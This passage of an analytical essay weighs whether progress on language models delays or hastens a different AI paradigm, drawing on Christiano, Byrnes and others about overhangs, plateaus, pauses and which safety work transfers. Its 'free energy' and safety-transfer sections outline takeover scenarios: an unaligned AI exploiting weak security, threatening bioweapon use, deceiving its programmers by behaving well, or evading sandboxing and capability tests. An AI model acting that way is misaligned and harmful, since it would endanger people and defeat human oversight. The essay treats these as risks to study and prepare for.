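He added that *g* can be negative and must average zero across all kinds of progress, because speeding everything up by one day brings the future exactly one day closer. He thought *g* was probably positive for all software and for investment in machine learning, but well below zero for more and better computing power. Buying up existing chips is different, because the next increase in computing power then has to wait for factories to make more.

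This makes it hard to defend the whole language-model boom with his argument, which supports speeding up a neglected part of AI while the rest continues at its old pace. The boom has sped up software, investment and chip production together, so its overall *g* may be close to zero, which would make the result about −1.

### Extending the argument to a different paradigm

Christiano's claim is about agents built on language models. To extend it to a different paradigm, one would have to show that faster progress on language models slows the successor down later, and that the extra time comes when people can do useful work on the successor.

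Progress on one paradigm may not reduce the improvements still available in another. Someone who writes a better scaffold for a language model leaves one fewer improvement for later developers of such agents. But the developers of a brain-like AGI would still have all the improvements to their own algorithm left to make. They would also have what Byrnes calls a "neuroscience overhang", the many existing papers on how the brain works. The owners of chips now used for language models could switch those chips to a better method.

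Neglect could even create an overhang, because if language models draw researchers away from a rival approach, easy improvements to it may accumulate until somebody returns to it. The signs in the formula then reverse, so a one-day delay now counts as +1 and the faster progress later subtracts *g* × *v*. With Christiano's central guesses, the two cancel out, and if *g* is 0.9, the net harm is equivalent to 0.8 days. Crowding out therefore makes people safer only if the rival doesn't catch up too quickly afterwards.

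A defender of OpenAI's strategy gave a different reason to keep improving language models. If developers held them back, agents trained mainly by reinforcement learning might overtake them before anyone noticed the danger. A critic replied that few people were working on such agents, so there was no need to race them, and that companies would turn language models into agents anyway. The prediction about language models has held up well, but the claim that few people were working on reinforcement learning agents is weaker now that Silver's company has raised more than a billion dollars to build one.

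It is also uncertain how useful extra time would be later. Byrnes thinks researchers must work out alignment and testing methods while the new paradigm still looks irrelevant, because there will be too little time afterwards. He also doubts that the new AI could help, because he expects that once it was good enough to contribute to alignment research, it could easily invent superintelligence. In his view, that would take only a little more trial and error, while alignment would still need difficult new ideas. Christiano, however, expects AI that can double the pace of AI research to greatly speed up alignment research too, though he doesn't assume that this would solve the problem.

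Some preparation takes a long time whatever the successor turns out to be. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building an AI safety community in China. It concludes that people cannot put off all the work that matters on long timelines without some loss.

The number of people preparing for a successor matters as much as the number of years they have. Suppose 50 people are working on the safety of a successor that is ten years away, which amounts to 500 person-years of work. If language models delay the successor by two years but draw away 15 of those people at the start, the remaining 35 will do only 420 person-years. If language models cause the same delay but bring ten more people into the work at the start, the total rises to 720.

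It isn't obvious which of these is closer to the truth. Byrnes imagines campaigners telling him that people had warned about future AI for decades and hardly anyone listened until they could point to language models. The boom has therefore probably increased the number of people who worry about AI. But most of them work on language models. When Byrnes opened the Alignment Forum, a website for safety research, in 2025, he had to scroll past 20 posts to find one that wasn't about language models and didn't assume they would lead to superintelligence.

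### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano tested his reasoning on an imaginary history in which a larger community of researchers trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, using more, but worse, computers. He thought this would have reduced the risk from AI. Developers would have found it very hard to increase their spending much further, so more progress would have required a lot of human research, which is slower and easier to regulate. AI would also have already been using a larger share of the world's computers, leaving less room for a sudden increase in the number of AI systems. He thought an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would plausibly have been several times slower.

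If GPT-4 had arrived in 2012, the world would have had ten fewer years to prepare for it. Christiano doubts that the preparation done between 2012 and 2022 outweighed the advantages of an early start. He was less in favour of speeding up AI in 2023, partly because society was by then investing much more in understanding it.

This imagined history has software arriving a decade early while chips improve on their actual schedule, but a GPT-4 in 2012 would probably have started a chip boom. Spending has also been easier to increase than Christiano's argument suggests. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, which is 2,900 times the cost of his imaginary model, though that sum covers much more than one training run.

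If the successor is a different paradigm, the result depends on how much computing power it needs. Computation was about 150 times more expensive in 2012 than in 2025 if its price halved every 1.8 years, the rate implied by the forecast for the five years after 2025. At 2012 prices, a training run of a thousand human lifetimes, the size of the inefficient early version that Greenblatt imagines, would have cost about $30 billion. Its inventors would have had to improve the method slowly before they could afford to use it. A run of the size Byrnes expects would have cost about $2 million. In that case, the inventors would have had ten more years of AI assistance from early language models, and expensive chips would hardly have slowed them down.

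### Whether overhangs lead to disaster

Critics complain that people who warn about overhangs seldom explain how one leads to catastrophe. One critic of OpenAI's reasoning noted that the usual story depends on another developer scaling up recklessly as soon as it becomes possible. Companies can use this imagined rival to justify scaling up themselves.

The same critic argued that early progress also creates unused potential, or an overhang. The leading companies work out how to train huge networks and connect thousands of chips, and chip makers design products for them. A reckless latecomer no longer has to solve those problems. The defender of OpenAI's strategy replied that if only a few developers stop, they slow progress only slightly and leave the overhang for somebody else. Regulation that bound everyone would avoid this, but the defender thought such regulation would be even harder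 to achieve than alignment.

There is little historical evidence that progress leaps forward after an outside interruption. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a war or a ban stopped a technology while its main input kept improving. The closest case was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 and did not properly resume until 1963, when a jet-powered car first broke the record. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years without quite reaching the old trend.

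AI Impacts suggests several reasons such cases are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely, and investors and skilled workers go elsewhere while it lasts. The input may also improve more slowly when it loses a major customer. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips, whereas jet engines did not depend on sales to racing drivers. Without the language-model boom, there would have been fewer advanced chips waiting for a successor, so it's doubtful that language models had to come early to prevent an overhang. A commenter on the article replied that AI might be an exception, because computing power may be its bottleneck and would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

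Two other cases resemble a change of paradigm more closely. The fourth generation of optical cables needed three changes that worked only together, so progress paused and then quickly returned to its earlier trend. Particle accelerators also improved in bursts as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. AI Impacts treats these cases separately because no outside event had held the technology back. Both cases show that a new design can end a technical pause or slowdown with a burst of progress. But the cables only caught up with their old trend, and Byrnes expects a far larger jump.

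### The dispute over "free energy"

Widely used language models might protect the world against a dangerous successor even if they did not delay it. Christiano makes this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky. He says that AI systems that do what people intend ("aligned" systems) could help with alignment research, demonstrate the danger of unaligned systems, and consume the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might use to grow explosively.

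Free energy here means opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet taken or closed off. It includes badly secured chips, profitable businesses nobody has started and people who are easy to manipulate. If safer AI systems had already helped companies fix their security and put spare chips to profitable use, a dangerous successor would have fewer of these opportunities.

Christiano expects many less powerful systems to come before one that could overwhelm humanity, because developers keep training AI to do impressive things. Each generation would use up some of the opportunities before the next arrived, and no single system would have to save the world.

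Byrnes replies that the amount of free energy depends on the ability of whoever is looking for it. A superintelligence may find a great deal to exploit in a world where a mediocre AI would find nothing left. He thinks a much more capable system could still outbid or crush mediocre AGIs even if they had been in use everywhere for five years. He concludes that if AI advanced in three or five steps, at least one step would still release enough free energy for the newest system to take over.

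Suppose, for illustration, that a superintelligence is a million times as capable as today's AI on some scale. If AI gets there in two equal steps, each system is a thousand times as capable as the one before. With five steps the ratio is about 16, and with twenty it is about 2. Christiano's argument is plausible if change is gradual enough that each system is twice as capable as its predecessor, but much less so if each is a thousand times as capable.

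Each generation also needs time to spread. If companies take a year to put a new system into wide use, twenty generations within two years would give little protection. Even years of wide use may not be enough, because finding a weakness does not help until somebody fixes it. Language models had been widely available for more than three years when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the agents still found weaknesses to exploit.

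Some opportunities exist only for an AI that is willing to do terrible things. For example, an unaligned system might threaten people with a biological weapon. Aligned systems would refuse to do this, so they could remove the opportunity only by helping to build defences, such as better detection of outbreaks. Some defences may be much harder to build than the weapons.

Byrnes also considers an AI that secures every data centre on Earth and then deletes itself. It would need enough power to defeat all its rivals, so the world would depend on one system behaving well. Christiano wants to avoid that situation, and Byrnes agrees that it would be terrible but sees no way around it.

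Better language models would help by narrowing the capability gap between them and the successor. If they became a thousand times as capable before the successor arrived, a millionfold gap would shrink to a thousandfold one. This is a good reason to think a later successor might be safer, provided the language models stayed safe and the successor did not improve by the same amount in the meantime. Byrnes, however, expects language models to reach their limits well short of superintelligence, which would leave a large gap however long the delay lasted.

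### Which safety work would carry over

A delay also helps less if people spend it on safety work that applies only to language models. Suppose a successor carries a 40% risk of catastrophe today, and each year of relevant safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. If all the work applies to the successor, the risk after five years is about 24%. If only a fifth of it applies, each year removes about a fiftieth of the remaining risk, and the risk after five years is about 36%.

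*Foom & Doom 1* gives reasons to expect that much of today's work would not carry over to a brain-like AGI. Governments can try to control language models by monitoring a few large data centres, but this would miss a project that needed only ten chips. Such monitoring would be much more useful if Greenblatt is right that the first brain-like AGI would need a large cluster.

Tests of what a finished model can do would also become less reliable. A brain-like AGI would keep learning, so it might fail a test of hacking skill and then teach itself to hack a week later. Testers would have to measure how quickly it learned and repeat the tests for as long as it was in use. Monitoring written reasoning would help only if the system reasoned in text. Alignment methods that rely on a model having first imitated people would be much less applicable.

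Some safety work depends less on how the AI is designed. Methods for isolating a system from the internet and limiting what it can reach would still be useful, although a much more capable system might find ways around them. Byrnes also thinks it would help slightly if governments announced that AI companies may cooperate on safety without breaking competition law, and he is tentatively open to changes in legal liability.

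Scientific knowledge about how AI systems fail may carry over too. Christiano argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that researchers could learn a lot from experiments before they faced a dangerous system. For example, they could study how an AI might behave well to deceive its programmers. If the successor also used neural networks, as Alexander expects, researchers might be able to adapt tools for examining what happens inside them. It is uncertain how much would transfer, since nobody has a brain-like AGI to try the tools on.

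Language models could also help with safety work on the successor, even if the methods for controlling language models did not apply to it. Byrnes welcomes such help, although he expects it to remain ordinary research assistance. A language model could search the neuroscience literature for clues about how the brain produces compassion, or write code to test a proposed reward function. Stronger models would make a delay more valuable if people used them for this work.

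Public evaluation may be the hardest practice to transfer to a successor. Outside experts can examine a leading language model without making it easy for everyone to build one, because training one takes a huge amount of computing power. Byrnes fears that if a small group could train the successor with little computing power, word of how it worked would set off a rush to build it. Keeping the method secret would avoid the rush but rule out public evaluation and most outside research on making the system safe.

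## What happens if language models plateau

People have been predicting a plateau in language models since around the time the models became famous. Fortune (2024), for example, published a commentary that October claiming that they were approaching their limits. Such predictions can mean three things. In a *stall*, models stop improving. In a *gap*, they keep improving but always lack some ability needed to transform the world. In a *bust*, investors stop paying for them. A stall might send people and money towards a successor, a bust might send them out of AI altogether, and a gap might keep them with language models.

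### What the evidence shows so far

Language model progress shows little sign of stalling. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later (Epoch AI, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). That gain of about 16 points a year is slightly more than the 14 a year that Epoch has measured since September 2024.

METR's time horizons can no longer show whether language models have plateaued. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours, but it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If the next three models all scored about 16 hours, nobody could tell from those scores whether the models had stopped improving or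 the tasks had become too easy.

Language models could still stall. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. In a footnote to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective*, Byrnes says his argument needs only a slowdown large enough for some other approach to overtake them.

Byrnes expects a gap, though in June 2026 he said he regretted calling it a plateau. He compares language models to chess programs. Stockfish 18, from 2026, easily beats Stockfish 17, which easily beats Stockfish 16, but none of them will ever take over the world. On a test made up half of chess puzzles and half of sports trivia, all three would get stuck at 50%. He thinks language models may also keep getting better at some things while staying bad at others that matter more. A rising benchmark index does not disprove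 this, because Stockfish's scores on an index made only of chess puzzles would keep rising too.

LeCun also expects a gap. He calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). Some evidence is consistent with this. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though its models' benchmark scores rose. But predictions about what language models will never do have often been wrong, as Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

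The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, illustrates the idea of a gap with towers. People can build them ever taller, but none will reach the moon, and eventually someone has to invent the rocket. Carlini used to think that AI might be like this. He objects that known physical laws limit towers, while no comparable law is known for language models. Byrnes says he has theoretical reasons for expecting a gap. He won't set them out in full because, if they are right, they might help someone build a dangerous AI, so outsiders cannot check the most important part of his case.

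It also matters how much today's models would have to change to reach AGI. One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that someone can doubt that scaling today's models will produce AGI, yet expect a transformer with a different training objective, or a language model with a different architecture, to get there. Today's AI companies could make either change with their current staff. If AGI requires a brain-like algorithm, they would find the change much harder.

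No bust has begun either. Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026) shows that companies are still buying chips fast. But McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that the share of firms seeing any effect on earnings from AI stayed at 37%, even though 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. A bust could happen without a plateau, because investors can lose patience with a technology that is still improving. Internet use, for example, kept growing after internet shares collapsed in 2000.

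### Where the people, money and chips would go

Alexander expects only a few months of confusion if scaling stops working. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he adds that when an old paradigm stopped making good use of extra computing power in the past, a new one allowed scaling to continue. He thinks the next paradigm would most likely start where language models left off and progress at the same rate. EDUCAUSE Review's *An AI Plateau?* similarly describes language models as one plateau on a longer climb that needs several more breakthroughs, but it does not suggest that the next one is only months away.

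Reasoning models fit Alexander's argument well. When Fortune's commentary appeared, OpenAI had been working for more than a year on training models to reason before they answered, so at least one lab had the next step ready when doubts about the previous one spread. But this step was a modification of language models, and among the smallest branches on Alexander's own tree. It is little evidence about whether the labs have a brain-like algorithm ready.

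Byrnes doubts that people find good algorithms as soon as they look for them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl published belief propagation, a method for updating many connected probabilities at once, in 1982, and Byrnes asks why nobody published it in 1962 or 1922. A commenter replied that few people would have bothered before there were computers to run it. Byrnes answered that Carl Friedrich Gauss had the basic idea for the fast Fourier transform, a quick way of splitting a signal into frequencies, in 1805, and that a computer from the 1960s could have run either method.

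Byrnes also gives an example from AI. Researchers have known for decades that people plan flexibly at several levels, from choosing a career to reaching for a cup, but in 2023 nobody could get this to work well in a machine. When a commenter suggested a recent method called diffusion planning, Byrnes replied that it was still at the toy-model stage. A lab whose language models had plateaued might have dozens of proposals like that, and might need months or decades to make one work. However, his second example of something people had failed to get working was reinforcement learning, and within two years the labs had made it a standard part of training language models.

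If language models plateaued, the resources freed for other paradigms would depend on what the labs could still sell. The labs would no longer need their largest training runs, but most customers would keep using the existing models, so the chips that serve them would stay in use. Engineers who know how to train on 100,000 chips would be available, though few of them would have ideas for a different paradigm.

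If there is a gap, the labs may release nothing. Alexander says they won't risk pursuing a new paradigm while scaling still works, and under Byrnes's hypothesis scaling could keep working for years by every measure the labs use. Their scores and revenue would keep rising, so they wouldn't spend months confused or search through old proposals. Language models would continue to crowd out rival approaches, and AI research assistants would keep improving.

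### What AI winters suggest about a bust

AI has been through two long downturns, called AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and the government withdrew support from most of the universities working on it. American military funding shrank around the same time. The second downturn followed a boom in expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987.

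Expectations had been very high. Carlini quotes the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicting in the 1970s that a machine would match an average person's general intelligence within three to eight years.

Neural networks eventually replaced expert systems as the leading approach, so the second AI winter is a rough test of what happens to a successor when the leader fails. Interest in neural networks rose in the late 1980s, and LeCun was training them to read handwritten digits by 1989. But the deep learning boom began only in 2012, twenty-five years after the collapse. The failure of expert systems did not free up enough money and talent for neural networks to take over quickly.

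The wait was due to slow computers as well as a lack of funding. A bust today would leave behind a large stock of fast chips and make them cheap. If prices fell by four-fifths, a thousand training runs of the size Byrnes expects would cost $2.6 million instead of $13 million. Some companies looking for alternatives have also raised enough money to survive several bad years. A bust would therefore most hurt approaches that need large teams or expensive large-scale tests, and might even help a small group that already had the right idea.

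### The effect on the successor's date

In the model of research effort, the successor's arrival date depends heavily on which kind of plateau occurs. At the same invented rates as before, a successor that needs 10 units of effort would arrive in year 10 at the baseline. With language models, 7.5 units would remain after the five years of reduced effort.

| After year five | Units of effort a year | Successor arrives |
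|---|---|---|
| Language models keep succeeding, and their tools help the search | 3 | year 7.5 |
| Stall, and resources move to the successor at once | 4 | year 6.9 |
| Stall, with six lost months before resources move | 0, then 4 | year 7.4 |
| Gap, and the search stays short of people | 0.5 | year 20 |
| Bust for five years, then baseline effort | 0.3, then 1 | year 16 |
| Permanent bust | 0.3 | year 30 |

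If language models stall and everyone changes course immediately, the successor arrives only about seven months earlier than it would if language models kept succeeding. A permanent bust delays it by more than twenty-two years. For the successor to arrive earlier than under continued success, effort after year five has to exceed 1.5 units a year, so even a partial shift of resources could be enough.

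The average arrival date can be misleading. If there were a 14% chance of a permanent bust and an 86% chance that resources moved immediately, the average would be about year 10, the same as the baseline. But the successor would most likely arrive in year 6.9, so anyone preparing for it should plan for that date.

### How far to trust the Lindy estimate

Alexander's other reason for expecting a new paradigm soon is Lindy's Law, which he used to estimate a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years.

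The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed the same rule in 1993. He had thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. If his visit came at a random moment in the Wall's life, there was a 50% chance that it was in the middle half of that life, which would mean the Wall had another 2⅔ to 24 years to stand. The Wall came down 20 years later. Alexander's estimate likewise treats 2026 as a random moment in the wait for the next paradigm.

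The physicist Carlton Caves objected in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000) that such a rule ignores everything else people know. It gives a woman on her fiftieth birthday a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In Caves's own analysis, learning that nine years have passed rules out any wait shorter than nine years and leaves the relative odds of the longer ones unchanged. Those odds have to come from a prior, the forecaster's beliefs before learning how much time has passed. Lindy's formula requires a prior that few people who study AI hold, in which a wait of more than two years is half as likely as one of more than a year, and a wait of more than two centuries is half as likely as one of more than a century.

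The nine years would be irrelevant if new paradigms came at a known, steady rate. If one came every twenty years on average, the chance of an advance within three years would be 14% however long ago the last one was. But nobody knows the rate, which supports Alexander's argument. Ord (2023) shows in *The Lindy Effect* that Lindy's pattern can arise even when the underlying rate is constant. This can happen, for example, when the forecaster is unsure of the rate, because each year without an advance makes slower rates more likely. Ord also notes that researchers have confirmed the effect for some kinds of thing and not for others. Alexander's list of six landmarks is too short to show which kind AI paradigms are.

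Laplace's rule, a closely related formula, starts from the odd assumption that the first attempt has a 50% chance of success, then lowers the chance after each failure. With one attempt a year since 2017, the chance that the next *m* years all fail is 10/(10 + *m*), almost the same as the 9/(9 + *m*) that Lindy's Law gives. With one attempt a day, the two formulas are practically identical, but Laplace's rule then assumes a 50% chance of success on the first day after the transformer appeared.

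Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* replaces Laplace's rule with a more flexible one for forecasting AGI. The forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first attempt, how firmly to hold that estimate, when to start counting and what counts as an attempt. In an earlier edition, the organisation, then named Open Philanthropy, called Laplace's 50% chance of success on the first attempt implausibly high. If the chance of a new paradigm in the first year is instead set at 5%, and the rest of the rule stays the same, the chance that the next *m* years all fail becomes 28/(28 + *m*). The median wait is then 28 years, and the chance of an advance within three years drops from 25% to about 10%.

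History gives some support for a low starting figure. In *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum discussion of the same work, one participant listed some of the best examples of rapid technological progress. These still took more than 50 years on average, even though the list omitted failed projects. But these technologies were transformative, and a new AI paradigm may be a smaller step.

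The choice of starting event matters just as much. The table applies Lindy's formula to five of Alexander's landmarks.

| Last comparable advance | Years before 2026 | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 | 60% | 83% |
| Chatbots trained with human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 43% | 71% |
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 25% | 53% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 16% | 38% |
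| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 5% | 14% |

The successor Byrnes expects probably belongs near the bottom of the table. He expects a bigger change than the transformer was, and he wrote in 2023 that the brain's networks are not "deep" in the sense that today's artificial ones are, though experts disagree about whether that matters. For the next ten years, his forecast of 5 to 25 years falls somewhere between the last two rows.

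Alexander also calls Lindy's Law a useful upper bound on the wait because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly, but this holds only if the growth has reached the people looking for something new. Suppose Lindy's Law applies to research rather than time, so that the median wait is the time needed to double all the research ever done on alternatives to language models. If the yearly amount of this research has doubled every two years since 2017, the median wait is just under two years. If it instead stayed level for seven years and then fell by half as language models drew people away, the median wait is sixteen years. Alexander's upper bound therefore assumes an answer to whether language models delay or hasten the successor.

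Even a 10% chance within three years would be alarming. But the 25% figure comes from Alexander's choice of landmark and prior, so it is weak evidence.

### What a plateau does to the case for language models

Byrnes complains that people keep treating "language models will plateau" as if it meant "AI is not dangerous". The writer Venkatesh Rao argued that a model trained on internet text would never become a powerful agent, but that an AI with a robot body might. Byrnes replies that if a powerful agent needs a body, somebody will build one. Another writer, Sarah Constantin, explained why she was not an "AI doomer", though she agreed that AGI would kill everyone by default. She disputed only that it would come soon and by scaling up language models.

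A plateau would not make language models harmless either. In 2023 Byrnes thought they might be powerful enough to overthrow humanity despite their weaknesses. He thought they probably were not, but he was not confident enough to discourage anyone from preparing for that possibility.

A plateau weakens the argument that language models are the safer route to transformative AI, meaning AI that radically changes the world, because their safety as a route is irrelevant if they never lead to it. Even Byrnes saw only a modest advantage, saying he would be "slightly less concerned" if he thought language models were enough.

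Even if language models never lead to superintelligence, their success could still buy time, because companies building chatbots can hire people who would otherwise have looked for a successor. Language models could also still hasten that successor. One commenter expected them to level off, but only after they had helped people create something better, which would later level off in the same way.

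A formula shows how the two arguments combine. Let *q* be the chance that language models reach transformative AI, and *a* the number of percentage points by which they would then reduce the risk of catastrophe compared with the successor. If they fall short, let *d* be the number of years by which their success delays the successor, negative if it arrives sooner, and *s* the reduction in risk from each year of delay. The benefit of their success is

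*q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *d* × *s*.

Suppose language models bring the successor forward by three years, and each year adds two percentage points of risk. If language models are certain to plateau, their success adds six points of risk, however safe they are. If they would be 30 points safer than the successor, their success reduces the overall risk once *q*, the chance that they don't plateau, passes about 17%. If they would be only five points safer, *q* has to pass 55%. If they instead delay the successor by three years, their success reduces the risk whatever the value of *q*. Someone who is sure of a plateau therefore needs to know only whether language models hasten or delay the successor (the sign of *d*), not how much safer they are.

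The formula leaves out catastrophes that language models might cause without transforming the world first. It also treats a year of delay as equally useful in every case, but if language models plateau, people might stop worrying about AI and waste the time.

### Whether a pause could backfire

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for a pause on large training runs. Byrnes warned in response that such a pause could speed up work on algorithms. He wants transformative AI to come later because he thinks people are slowly getting better prepared for it. He thought a pause might be good in the case of designs between a scaled-up language model and a very different kind of AI, which he described only as a broad category.

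A commenter replied that language models speed up coding, writing and research, so pausing them should slow the search for a successor or at worst make no difference. Byrnes accepted this as one consideration among several. A pause might slow the search because it would mean worse research assistants and less profit to spend on research, and because progress on algorithms might need experiments on the scale of GPT-4. But the largest training runs might be distracting people from better algorithms. And if nobody could win by spending more, it would be cheaper to reach the cutting edge, so a wider variety of researchers would compete there on ideas alone. On balance he expected a pause to speed up progress on algorithms, though without much confidence.

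The commenter thought the answer depended on whether new algorithms would be found faster by the present search with steadily improving AI tools or by a larger search without those improvements. The commenter leaned towards the former, partly because plenty of people were probably already working on algorithms and saying little about it.

Anthropic's 2026 evidence supports the commenter more than the 2023 evidence did, because AI assistance now appears to make a large difference to at least one lab. But a pause on larger training runs would leave the existing assistants in place, so the search for a successor would miss out only on future improvements to them. A pause might also frighten investors, and if it started a bust, it could delay the successor by far more than the extra work on algorithms brought it forward.

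Byrnes and the commenter also disagreed about what a pause would teach people. It could be practice for a later, more important pause, but Byrnes feared that if nothing frightening happened, people would remember it as an overreaction and refuse to pause again. The commenter thought organisers could prevent this by stating the pause's goal in advance, such as a certain amount of progress in understanding how the models work. Byrnes added that he might be wrong about the plateau, which was another reason to pause.

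Byrnes proposed slowing algorithmic progress directly. He asked researchers not to publish ideas that could lead to transformative AI, and asked their managers to stop basing pay, hiring and promotion on publications. He pointed out that companies in most other industries, such as SpaceX, publish far less than AI companies do. Chollet blamed this kind of secrecy for setting AGI back by years. Byrnes expected his appeal to gain "maybe a bit" of time, and said he had no better ideas.
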